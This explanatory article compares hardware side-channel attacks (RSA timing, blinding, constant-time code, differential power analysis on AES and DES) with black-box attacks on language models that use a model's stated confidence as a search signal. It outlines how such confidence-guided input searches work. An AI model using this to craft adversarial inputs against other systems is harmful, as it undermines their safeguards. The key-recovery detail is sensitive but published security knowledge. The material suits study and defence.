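# Side-channel attacks on cryptographic hardware compared with attacks guided by a language model's stated confidence, and which countermeasures carry over

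## What leaks from a chip, and what a language model says about its own certainty

A side-channel attack extracts a secret from a device by measuring how the device behaves while it works, without attacking the mathematics of its cipher. The secret is usually a key, a long number stored in a bank card, phone or server. Anyone who learns the key can decrypt messages or sign them as the owner. Even when the cipher is sound, the time a chip takes to calculate and the current it draws can vary with the key. Engineers call an output like this a side channel if it depends on a secret and nobody meant the device to give it off.

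Side-channel leakage is older than the microchip. According to a declassified document of the US National Security Agency, an engineer at Bell Telephone noticed in 1943 that spikes on an oscilloscope matched the decrypted output of an encrypting teletype. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) describes attacks on language models that return only text, guided by the confidence each model stated in its answers. Hardware engineers have had about thirty years to develop defences against timing and power attacks, and these would be easier to reuse if the two problems were alike. They may not be, because a chip leaks information through its power draw by accident, while a model states its confidence because somebody asked for it.

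### From a measurement to a key

Side-channel attacks differ widely in equipment and mathematics, but they share four steps, all of which appear in a simple example. Suppose a door lock has a four-digit code, and its program compares the typed code with the correct one digit by digit, stopping at the first mismatch.

First, an output depends on the secret. The lock takes slightly longer to refuse a code whose first digit is right. Second, the attacker chooses the inputs, here by typing codes, though in many attacks she only needs to know them. Third, she combines many measurements. A trace is one recording of a side channel during one run of the device, and a single trace may be mostly noise, because the delay she is looking for can be smaller than the random variation in the lock's timing. Averaging a hundred independent traces cuts the random error to a tenth, so if the noise doubles, she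 needs four times as many traces for the same accuracy. Fourth, she tests each guess against the measurements. If the first digit is 7, codes that begin with 7 should take longer on average than the rest. She checks this for all ten digits, keeps the one that fits, and goes on to the second digit.

An attacker saves work by guessing the secret one piece at a time. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, but guessing each digit separately takes at most forty guesses, each repeated often enough to overcome the noise. A real key is too long for anyone to try every value, which is why guessing it in pieces matters so much.

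An attacker with black-box access to a chip can send it inputs and read its outputs but cannot see inside it. She can also measure how long the chip takes to respond.

### Changing an input word by word

People who attack machine-learning models often have black-box access too, but they may be looking for an input that makes the model give a particular output rather than for a secret key. An attacker with access to the model's internals can compute a gradient, which shows how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output, and use it to choose which changes to make. An attacker without that access has to try changes and observe the outputs.

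As a harmless example, suppose a hospital runs its leaflets through a classifier that sorts text into "plain" and "technical" and returns a score between 0 and 1 for "plain". An editor wants the sentence "The patient should ingest the tablet prior to retiring" to pass as plain, but it scores 0.22 and needs more than 0.5. She replaces "ingest" with "swallow", and keeps the change because the score rises to 0.34. Changing "tablet" to "pill" lowers the score to 0.33, so she changes it back. Replacing "prior to" with "before" raises the score to 0.46, and replacing "retiring" with "going to bed" raises it to 0.63, so the sentence passes.

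Computer scientists call this hill climbing. The editor needed only an optimisation signal, which is any output that shows whether a changed input is closer to the goal. She learned nothing about how the classifier works. The quality of the signal depends on what the system returns, and there are four cases to distinguish.

The systems that reveal the most return a score for every possible class, though many commercial services return scores for only the top few. Some interfaces to language models return log-probabilities instead. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns each a probability. The log-probability is the logarithm of that number, so 0.9 becomes about −0.1 and 0.01 about −4.6. If the whole answer is the single word "plain", the log-probability works much like a score. For longer answers, it measures how likely the particular wording is, not how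 likely the claim is to be true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, pointed out that a true claim may have a low log-probability in every phrasing because there are many ways to phrase it. A false sentence can also have a high log-probability because each word fits naturally after the last, as in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*

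Label-only access returns the final answer and no score. The editor would have got "technical" after each of her first three swaps and could not have told the two useful ones from the useless one. This slows the search but does not stop it. Label-only attacks on text commonly start with a heavily altered version that already gets the wanted label and then work back towards the original, which Formento and colleagues note takes a great many queries. A richer output does not always produce a better attack. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found only one designed for services that return just the top few scores. They built a stronger one, but it still did worse than an existing attack that used only labels. They suspected that the setting was technically difficult as well as neglected.

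The last case is a chatbot that returns only free text. For a single question, this often amounts to label-only access, but a user can also ask for more than the answer, such as how confident the chatbot is in it.

### Asking a model how sure it is

Verbalised confidence is the degree of certainty that a language model states in words or numbers. The simplest way to get it is to ask for a number from 0 to 100 along with the question. Researchers have also given the model a list of phrases to choose from, such as "almost certain", asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and asked in a separate conversation how likely a given answer is to be right.

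Two measures of quality recur in this literature, and they come apart in a way that matters here. The first concerns calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

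$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 95% confidence on 60 of them and gets 48 right (80%), and it states 70% confidence on the other 40 and gets 26 right (65%). Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by each group's share of the questions, is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

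The second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The model above scores 0.59 because it so often gives 95% confidence for wrong answers too.

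A model can be well calibrated even when its stated confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Xiong and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-4 solved 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was 0.064, which is close to ideal, but its confidence was the same for right and wrong answers.

Anyone who searches as the editor did cares mostly about how the model's stated confidence ranks different versions of an input. A model that overstates its confidence by 15 points across the board is badly calibrated, but its stated confidence still goes up or down with each change. AUROC is only a rough guide to this ranking because it compares answers to different questions, whereas a search compares slightly different versions of one input.

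Early results on stated confidence were mixed. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, using its own success rate on each type of question as the target confidence. On a new kind of problem with several correct answers, the stated numbers had a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms), against 37.4 for probabilities computed from the answer text. On multiplication and division, the stated numbers did worse, at 15.5 against 10.4. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, then found that chatbots could state their confidence usefully without special training. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.078 for the model's own probabilities, which the researchers estimated by sampling ten answers per question because many providers did not return them. Xiong and colleagues' results were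 less encouraging. GPT-4 averaged an AUROC of 0.63 across eight sets of questions, and the models they tested mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five.

### Where the number comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether a model's stated confidence is just the log-probability put into words. They did this by intervening on the internal activity of language models, mainly the open model Gemma 3 27B. In one experiment, they took the activity at the line break just after the answer in a case where the model had stated low confidence, and copied it into a case where it had stated high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying from another high-confidence case did not have this effect. So the model forms an estimate of its confidence along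 with the answer, before it reaches the request to state its confidence, and retrieves that estimate later.

That estimate differs from the log-probabilities. Six measures based on them together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. On this evidence, a provider that switches off log-probabilities leaves most of what goes into stated confidence untouched. As ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *ConfidenceBench*, commercial interfaces often restrict token probabilities, but a request for stated confidence works on any of them.

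However, a model may not state the estimate it holds internally. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Simple classifiers trained on the same models' internal activity still separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8.

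### A few favourite numbers

The habit that Xiong's group saw in 2023 has survived into much stronger models. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, over three standard sets of questions. None used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Four of the six:

| Model | Commonest value | Share of answers at the top three values | AUROC | ECE |
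|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42% of answers) | 85% | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 0.74 | 0.17 |

High accuracy does not explain the pile-up near the top of the scale, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it stated 100. Part of the cause seems to be a habit of using certain numbers, perhaps picked up from how people write about confidence. Round numbers were still more common when Dai and Wang set unusual ranges such as 0 to 73, and the models' answers still clustered near the top when the scale started at 60. Lin and colleagues had suspected a similar habit in their GPT-3, which seemed to produce a given percentage only if that exact figure had appeared in its training.

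Yet the AUROC column is respectable. A handful of values, unevenly used, can still put right answers above wrong ones much of the time.

Results from later in 2026 agree, with exceptions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated confidence between 90 and 100 for almost all its answers, averaging about 98, but was right about 82% of the time. The stated confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range and that its accuracy rose steadily with its stated confidence, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed close to 25% or above 80%. Their test included questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, so it gave models more reason to state low confidence than an ordinary exam does. In *Does a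 Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Over the 87 that survived an audit, the stated chances reached an AUROC of 0.714, even though these were research problems and estimates below 50% had been excluded.

### Training for better numbers

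Developers can also train for calibration directly. The best-known recipe, RLCR, comes from Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a plain account of it. The model earns a reward of

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong answer at 0.9 costs 0.81. The expected penalty is smallest when *c* equals the true chance of being right, so overstating does not pay.

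Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* why this does not cure the clustering. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the outputs it produces, so the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states that value. Before training, the models they sampled gave values below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, so training rarely had a chance to reward low values. When they applied RLCR to the open model Qwen3-8B, ECE fell during training while AUROC stayed flat, though on their eight mathematics benchmarks the finished model had a higher AUROC than the untrained one (0.82 against 0.72). Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard benchmark than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

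Their remedy is ordinary fine-tuning beforehand, on examples spread evenly across the whole confidence scale. With it, ECE on the mathematics benchmarks dropped from 0.145 to 0.086, AUROC rose to 0.86, and the peaks at the most common values flattened. Better calibration helps honest users decide when to trust an answer, and it also makes the stated number more informative to anyone else who reads it.

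The same experiments show that confidence stated on a coarse scale still carries much of the information about whether an answer is right. With RLCR alone, AUROC was 0.82 whether the model stated its confidence in steps of 0.01 or 0.05, presumably because it was using round numbers anyway. A scale of ten digits gave 0.79, and the three words "low", "medium" and "high" gave 0.74. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than 0 to 100 in every model they tested, though 0 to 5 was worse. In both studies the model itself answered on the coarse scale, which is not quite the same as a provider rounding a finer number afterwards.

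## Recovering an RSA key from how long the computation takes

The door lock described earlier takes longer to refuse a code that starts with the right digit. Attackers have also recovered keys from the running times of software for RSA, a public-key cipher from 1977. This software doesn't compare anything with the key, but the key determines which calculations it performs, and some take longer than others.

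### Raising a number to a secret power

The arithmetic of RSA is short, and García Escartín (2026), in *A Bleichenbacher bit-by-bit oracle attack from partial message knowledge*, sets it out in a paragraph. The owner picks two large primes, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *N* together with a number *e*. Another number, *d*, stays secret. A message is itself a number *M*, and anyone can encrypt it by computing *C* = *M*^*e* mod *N*, where "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. The owner gets the message back with

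$$M = C^d \bmod N$$

Anyone who could split *N* into *p* and *q* could calculate *d*, but nobody knows an efficient way to split *N* on an ordinary computer when the primes are large.

In a toy example, *p* = 5 and *q* = 11 give *N* = 55, with public exponent *e* = 3 and private exponent *d* = 27. Encrypting the message 2 gives 2³ = 8, and decrypting 8 gives 8²⁷ mod 55 = 2.

A real *d* can have more than 600 decimal digits, so the software can't multiply by *C* *d* times. Instead, it goes through the binary digits (bits) of *d*. In binary, 27 is 11011. The software starts with 1 and takes the bits from left to right. For each bit, it multiplies the result by 8 if the bit is 1, then squares the result unless that was the last bit. After every multiplication or squaring, it keeps only the remainder.

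| Bit of *d* | Multiply by 8 | Square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 8 = 8 | 8² = 64, remainder 9 |
| 1 | 9 × 8 = 72, remainder 17 | 17² = 289, remainder 14 |
| 0 | no multiplication, still 14 | 14² = 196, remainder 31 |
| 1 | 31 × 8 = 248, remainder 28 | 28² = 784, remainder 14 |
| 1 | 14 × 8 = 112, remainder 2 | finished |

Each 1 in the key requires an extra multiplication, so the total time depends on how many 1s the key contains. An attacker can't work out their positions from that number alone.

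### Guessing one bit and checking the variance

In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), Kocher described how to recover the whole key from running times, though he noted that one might expect them to reveal only how many of its bits are 1. The attack works because multiplying and then taking a remainder takes longer for some numbers than for others. An attacker who knows the ciphertext and the software can do the same multiplication on her own computer and work out how long it should have taken.

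The attacker starts with a set of ciphertexts and the total time the device spent on each. She doesn't have to choose the ciphertexts, so eavesdropping can be enough. If she already knows the first few bits of the key, she can repeat the calculation for each ciphertext up to the first unknown bit. The device then multiplied and squared if that bit is 1, but only squared if it is 0. She predicts how long this step took under each guess and subtracts that time from the measured total.

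The right guess removes something that really did make the totals differ, so what remains varies less from one ciphertext to the next. A wrong guess subtracts numbers that have nothing to do with what the device did, which makes the remaining times vary more. Here is an example with four ciphertexts and invented times in microseconds:

| Ciphertext | Measured total | Step if the bit is 1 | What remains | Step if the bit is 0 | What remains |
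|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 198 | 21 | 177 | 14 | 184 |
| B | 204 | 27 | 177 | 12 | 192 |
| C | 198 | 23 | 175 | 10 | 188 |
| D | 200 | 25 | 175 | 12 | 188 |
| Variance | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, falls from 6 to 1 if she guesses 1 and rises to 8 if she guesses 0, so the bit is 1. A guess of 1 subtracts more time from every row, but this doesn't matter because the comparison depends only on the spread. In real measurements the variances add and subtract exactly only on average, and she would need far more than four ciphertexts.

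Kocher also estimated how many she would need. Say the calculation has *w* steps, she has *j* accurate timings, and she is comparing a correct guess for the first *b* steps with one that goes wrong after step *c*. The chance that the correct guess leaves the smaller variance is about

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{j\,(b-c)}{2\,(w-b)}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Kocher tried this on RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit, running on a 120 MHz Pentium. A full exponentiation took 0.42 seconds on average with a standard deviation of only 235 microseconds, or about one part in 1,800. For 250 timings and the first of 127 steps, the formula gives 0.84. In the experiment, the correct guess left the smaller variance in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88.5%.

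That can be reliable enough even for a key with over a hundred steps, because the early steps are the hardest. As she learns more of the key, fewer unknown steps remain to add noise. She can also detect a wrong bit soon afterwards, because it makes all the numbers she then calculates wrong, and none of her later guesses reduces the variance as it should. She can then go back and try the other value. She uses the same timings for every bit, and the number of timings she needs grows only in proportion to the length of the exponent.

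Kocher pointed out that multiplying every time and throwing the result away when the bit is 0 doesn't prevent the attack. The number squared next still depends on the bit, and so does the time the squaring takes.

### A web server half a mile away

For some years, people considered timing attacks a problem for smart cards and other small devices. Most experts expected the many programs running on a busy server to hide any differences in decryption time. Common RSA software also used a shortcut that does the calculation separately modulo *p* and modulo *q* and then combines the results, which can be up to four times as fast. This defeats Kocher's attack because *p* and *q* are secret, so an attacker can't work out the intermediate values.

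In *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (2003), Brumley and Boneh got around this by targeting *q* itself. They attacked OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source library for encrypted web connections. Its multiplication routine sometimes has to subtract *q* once more at the end to bring the result into range. This happens more often as the number sent for decryption approaches *q* from below, and much less often once the number has passed *q*. The decryption time therefore changes abruptly at *q*, and an attacker can look for that change.

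Brumley and Boneh searched for *q* one bit at a time, starting with the largest. Once the attacker knows the top bits, she sends one number made of those bits followed by zeros, and then the same number with the next bit set to 1. If the two decryption times differ a lot, *q* lies between the numbers and its next bit is 0. If the times are close, both numbers are below *q* and the bit is 1. OpenSSL also switched between two multiplication methods depending on the size of the numbers, which pushed the times in the opposite direction for many of the bits, so they looked at the size of the difference and ignored its sign.

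The key had 1,024 bits, so *q* had 512. The attack needed to recover only the top 256, because a known algorithm finds the rest. For each bit, it timed 400 neighbouring values around each of the two numbers, seven times per value. That makes 2 × 400 × 7 × 256 = 1,433,600 queries, and a typical attack took about two hours. It worked against an Apache web server in another building half a mile away, with three routers in between. The server rejected all these requests because they didn't decrypt to properly formatted messages, but it had to decrypt them before it could check the format.

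The size of the leak depended on details that programmers would not usually consider relevant to security. When Brumley and Boneh added six do-nothing instructions to a test program, which only shifted the later code in memory, the time difference at one bit of *q* changed sign. They recovered the key from a copy of OpenSSL compiled without optimisation in fewer than 359,000 queries. They concluded that a library that passes a timing test may fail it after a small patch, and that developers should rely on defences built into the algorithm.

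### Random delays, blinding and constant-time code

Since these attacks depend on tiny timing differences, an obvious defence is to hide them by adding random delays. Kocher calculated the effect for a device whose times have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds and which an attacker can break with 1,000 measurements. If the device adds a random delay with a standard deviation of one second, the noise becomes 100 times as large, so the attacker needs 100² = 10,000 times as many measurements, or ten million. Kocher thought this was more than most attackers could gather, but still not a margin that cryptographers would normally accept. The defence also makes the device much slower, because a delay that varies so widely has to last several seconds on average.

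The delay fails because it doesn't depend on the key or the ciphertext. It adds the same amount to every ciphertext's average time, so the differences between those averages don't change, and an attacker who takes enough measurements will find them.

Kocher's preferred defence was blinding, which randomises the input to a secret computation so that its timing no longer depends on the input the attacker chose. Suppose a device using the toy key receives the ciphertext 8. It picks a random number, say 3, and encrypts it with the public key to get 3³ = 27. It multiplies this by the ciphertext to get 8 × 27 = 216, which leaves a remainder of 51. It then raises 51, instead of 8, to the power 27. The result is 6, which is the message times 3, so the device divides by 3 to recover the message, 2.

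The attacker knows 8, but the device ran the slow exponentiation on 51, and she can't predict step times for a number she doesn't know. If she sends 8 again, the device picks another random number. More measurements don't help her, because the exponentiation time no longer depends on what she sent. Brumley and Boneh repeated their attack on a version of OpenSSL with blinding switched on, and it failed. The version they had broken already included blinding, but it was off by default. OpenSSL and several other libraries turned it on because of their work.

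Blinding slows the computation by only 2% to 10%, depending on the implementation, according to Brumley and Boneh. The device also needs a good source of random numbers, because an attacker who can guess the random number can use the timings as if there were no blinding. Kocher avoided calling the defence provably secure. An attacker can still estimate roughly how many 1s the key contains from the average time, though the known methods for completing a partly known key need consecutive bits, not a count. To hide the count as well, the device can add a random multiple of (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) to *d* before each use. In the toy example, (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is 40, so raising 8 to the power 67 gives the same answer as raising it to the power 27, but the device works through different bits.

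The running time of constant-time code doesn't depend on secret data, so an attacker has no timing differences that reveal the key. Secrets must not affect which instructions run or which memory addresses the program reads, and the programmer has to avoid instructions that are faster for some numbers than for others. Suppose a program has to pick *x* if a secret bit is 1 and *y* if it is 0. An ordinary program tests the bit and jumps to one of two places. A constant-time program runs the same instructions in both cases. It turns the bit into a mask of all ones if the bit is 1 or all zeros if it is 0, ANDs *x* with the mask and *y* with the mask's complement, and ORs the two results.

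This slows the program, because every operation has to take as long as the slowest one and many shortcuts are off limits. Brumley and Boneh ranked it below blinding because they thought such code was harder to write and maintain. For example, if a program does a dummy calculation just to fill time, the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) may delete it because nothing uses the result. They gave the same second-place ranking to a scheme that rounds response times up to fixed steps.

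### Keeping the code constant

Both defences have gaps. Blinding has one at the end, when the device divides out the random number and is left with the real message. This matters because RSA software puts a message into a fixed format, called padding, before encrypting it. Daniel Bleichenbacher showed in 1998 that an attacker who can tell whether a decrypted message has the right format can gradually work out the message, though not the key, by sending many altered copies of a captured ciphertext.

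In *Everlasting ROBOT*, Kario (2023) found that libraries with blinding still leaked information through their response times. OpenSSL did its last multiplication with general-purpose arithmetic, which drops leading zeros to save memory, so smaller results took slightly less time to handle. The difference was just under 30 nanoseconds in a response of 381 microseconds, less than one part in 10,000. On a computer tuned to reduce noise, about 10,000 measurements of each kind of message were enough to detect it. A Python library built on OpenSSL had another leak about twenty times as large, which Kario used to decrypt a complete message in about nine hours on an ordinary laptop. In February 2023, OpenSSL released a fix that does the last multiplication in constant time. García Escartín notes that exploitable padding leaks still appear occasionally.

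Compiling constant-time code can also stop it from running in constant time. To make a program faster, a compiler may replace a calculation that uses a mask with a jump. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight well-known cryptographic libraries for six types of processor, using many versions and settings of two common compilers. Of the 5,716 resulting programs, 7.5% contained a secret-dependent jump that the compiler had introduced. One affected library was HACL\*, whose developers had proved mathematically that its source code was free of side channels. Newer compilers seemed to cause more of these problems than older ones. Not every such jump lets an attacker recover a key, and Schneider and colleagues didn't test how many do.

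In at least one case, a single secret-dependent jump was enough to reveal a key. The security company PQShield examined the reference code for Kyber, a key-agreement method that should withstand quantum computers and that the US standards institute NIST has adopted as ML-KEM. A compiler had put one such jump into a calculation that took more than 100,000 processor cycles. By timing the whole calculation, PQShield recovered a key in less than ten minutes on a laptop.

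Schneider and colleagues left out instructions that run faster for some numbers than for others, which had already caused leaks in Kyber. In *KyberSlash*, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) traced two leaks in the reference code to divisions by the fixed number 3,329. Division is slow and its duration varies, but compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with multiplication, so a programmer who checked the compiled code would probably have seen no problem. Under a common setting that makes programs smaller, the compiler GCC keeps the division. On a Raspberry Pi 2, a small hobby computer, the division took 20 cycles longer once the number to be divided reached 3,329. Using chosen ciphertexts, Bernstein and colleagues recovered the key on this computer in all ten attempts, within two to four hours each. On a simpler chip that could count its own cycles exactly, they used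 the other leak and needed 6,144 ciphertexts and about four minutes.

The same mistake appeared a year later in a library for ML-DSA, NIST's related standard for digital signatures. In January 2026, RustSec, which publishes security warnings for the Rust programming language, reported that the library divided secret-derived data. RustSec warned that precise timing could reveal information about the signing key, but did not demonstrate a key recovery. Velvindron (2026) raised the problem on a cryptographers' forum under the title *ML-DSA implementation CVE CVE-2026-22705*. Tony Arcieri, one of the library's maintainers, replied that they had added an automatic check for divisions after KyberSlash, but it had missed this one, possibly because of exceptions in its settings. Others in the thread thought it wrong to blame the compiler for a division the programmer had written.

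OpenSSL's developers had a similar experience with SM2, a cipher used in China. They fixed a timing leak in one part of its code. According to a post on the oss-sec mailing list, somebody reported another leak in May 2026, in a loop in the same file that the fix hadn't changed. This leak reveals only roughly three bits of information about the key, and nobody has shown that an attacker can use it to recover the rest.

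Better tools should catch more of these mistakes, but each covers only some of them. *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an addition to the compiler LLVM that lets programmers mark a choice between two values so that no optimisation turns it into a jump. Daniel Bernstein objected in the forum thread that this does not protect divisions or comparisons, and that the firm's own example contained a comparison that a compiler could still turn into variable-time code. Bernstein and colleagues had modified Valgrind, a program that monitors other programs as they run, to report divisions that depend on secrets, and had tried it on more than 1,000 implementations. Matthias Kannwischer, one of those colleagues, uses the modified version to test two post-quantum libraries. The tests cover 242 combinations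 of processor, compiler and settings, because code that runs in constant time under one combination may not do so under another.

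## Recovering a key from a smart card's power use

Code that runs in constant time can still reveal its key through the power the chip draws. An attacker who has the smart card can measure its current thousands of times during a single encryption, which gives her far more data than one running time. In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun described how to extract a key from such measurements and reported doing so with almost 50 different products.

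### Why the current follows the data

A chip's transistors are tiny switches that use a little current when they turn on or off. The chip draws more current when more of them switch, and which ones switch depends partly on the numbers it is handling. Suppose a register, a small store inside the processor, holds 00000000. Writing 00000001 over it changes one bit, while writing 11111111 changes eight and usually takes more current.

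To measure the card's power use, the attacker puts a small resistor in its power or ground line and records the voltage across it. By 1999, a fast enough recorder cost less than $400. At five million measurements a second, a calculation that lasts a millisecond gives a trace of 5,000 points.

An attacker can sometimes read a key from a single power trace. The RSA software described earlier does an extra multiplication for each 1 in the key. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) shows a trace in which each multiplication appears as a taller bump than a squaring, so anyone can read the key bit by bit. Constant-time code removes most such patterns, but it doesn't make power use constant. The paper also shows two runs of another routine that took equally long but had visibly different traces.

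The remaining differences are often too small to see. In one of the 1999 experiments, a single bit changed the current by about 40 microamps, while other causes made the current at that moment vary by several times as much. Differential power analysis detects these small differences by averaging measurements.

### Sorting traces by a guessed bit

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. In its 128-bit version, the key has 16 bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. The chip first combines each byte of the message with a byte of the key using XOR, which gives a 1 where their bits differ and a 0 where they agree. It then looks up the result in a public table, the S-box, which replaces each of the 256 values with another.

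An attacker who knows the messages can guess one byte of the key and calculate what the S-box output would have been in each encryption. She sorts the traces into two groups by the last bit of that output, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. If her guess is right, the groups differ in a bit the chip actually handled, and the difference spikes at the moment the chip handled it. A wrong guess sorts the traces more or less at random, so the averages are nearly the same.

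Here are four traces for two guesses at the key byte. The S-box values behind the bits are real, but the power measurements are invented:

| Message byte | Power at the lookup | Last bit if the key byte is 103 | Last bit if it is 102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 116 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 118 | 1 | 1 |
| 99 | 121 | 0 | 1 |
| 119 | 123 | 0 | 0 |
| Average power when the bit is 1 | | 117 | 119.5 |
| Average power when the bit is 0 | | 122 | 119.5 |

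In the first row, 103 XOR 103 is 0, which the S-box replaces with 99, an odd number, so the last bit is 1. With a guess of 102, the XOR gives 1 and the S-box replaces it with 124, an even number, so the last bit is 0. The averages differ by 5 for a guess of 103 and not at all for 102, so 103 is the better guess.

The two averages for 103 are close to those that Kocher and colleagues measured in 2011 on a smart card whose correct key byte was 103. They recorded 4,000 encryptions of random messages. At the lookup, the power averaged 116.9 units when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. Individual measurements had a standard deviation of about 10 in both groups, so one trace gave very little information about the bit. Another chip might use more power for a 1 than for a 0, but the attack would work equally well.

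The attacker doesn't need to know when the lookup happens either. She subtracts the averages at every point along the traces, and a spike in the difference shows when it occurs. In *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers*, Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues thought the method was so powerful because it works for someone who knows little about how the device is built.

Some wrong guesses also produce spikes. In one S-box of the older cipher DES, a particular wrong guess gets a certain output bit wrong in 60 of 64 cases, which produces a spike nearly as large as the right guess does, but in the opposite direction. The attacker can tell the right guess from the wrong ones by repeating the test with another output bit, because the pattern of false spikes changes from bit to bit.

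### Small pieces of a large key

AES-128 has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, but an attacker can guess the key one byte at a time because each S-box output in the first round depends on only one key byte. Trying all 256 values for each of the 16 bytes takes 4,096 tests, and the attacker can run them all on the same set of traces.

The attack works only near the start or end of the encryption. AES repeats its steps in ten rounds, and by the end of the first round it has mixed the bytes together, so later values depend on too many key bytes to guess at once. The attacker therefore works forward from the message through the first round, or backward from the encrypted text through the last.

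Moving from AES-128 to AES-256 multiplies the work of a brute-force search by 2¹²⁸ but only doubles the work of a side-channel attack. The side-channel attack guesses each key byte separately, so the 32 bytes of an AES-256 key take 32 × 256 = 8,192 (2¹³) guesses. *Circuit-Level Techniques for Side-Channel Attack Resilience* (Sen and Ghosh, 2024) compares this figure with the 2²⁵⁶ keys of a brute-force search.

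The 1999 attack was on DES, which has a 56-bit key. Each of its eight S-boxes uses six key bits per round. In *DES and Differential Power Analysis*, Goubin and Patarin describe drawing 64 curves, one for each value of those six bits, and looking for the one that stands out. Repeating this for all eight S-boxes takes 512 curves and recovers 48 bits of the key. The attacker can find the last eight bits by trying all 256 combinations.

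### How many traces the noise costs

How many traces does she need? Say the measurements at one point have a standard deviation σ, and the bit she is predicting changes the average by δ. She has *N* traces in two equal groups. The mean of *N*/2 measurements has a variance of 2σ²/*N*, and subtracting two such means adds their variances, which gives 4σ²/*N*. The standard error of the difference is the square root of this:

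$$\text{standard error} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

To see a difference δ at four standard errors, she needs δ = 8σ/√*N*, or

$$N = \left(\frac{8\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The attacker needs 6,400 traces if the noise is ten times the difference, and 25,600 if it is twenty times. On the 2011 smart card, the noise σ was only about twice the difference δ, so about 256 traces would have been enough. Kocher's group used 4,000, which made the spike more than 15 standard errors high.

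Four standard errors is a reasonable threshold when the attacker tests a single moment. Chance alone produces a difference that large about once in 16,000 tries, and she is making 256 guesses. If she also searches thousands of moments, she should use a stricter threshold, but raising it from four standard errors to six requires only 2.25 times as many traces.

Recording the traces needn't take long. Tattikota and Immler (2026), in *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2*, collected about 59 traces a second from a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. At that rate, recording 25,600 traces takes a little over seven minutes.

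Like the random delays that Kocher considered for timing attacks, noise multiplies the attacker's work by a fixed factor but doesn't stop the attack. Whether the factor is large enough depends on how many traces the attacker can collect. In 1999, Kocher and colleagues acknowledged that noise might make an attack require more traces than an attacker could feasibly collect. A designer can also reduce the number of traces available by limiting how often the chip uses one key.

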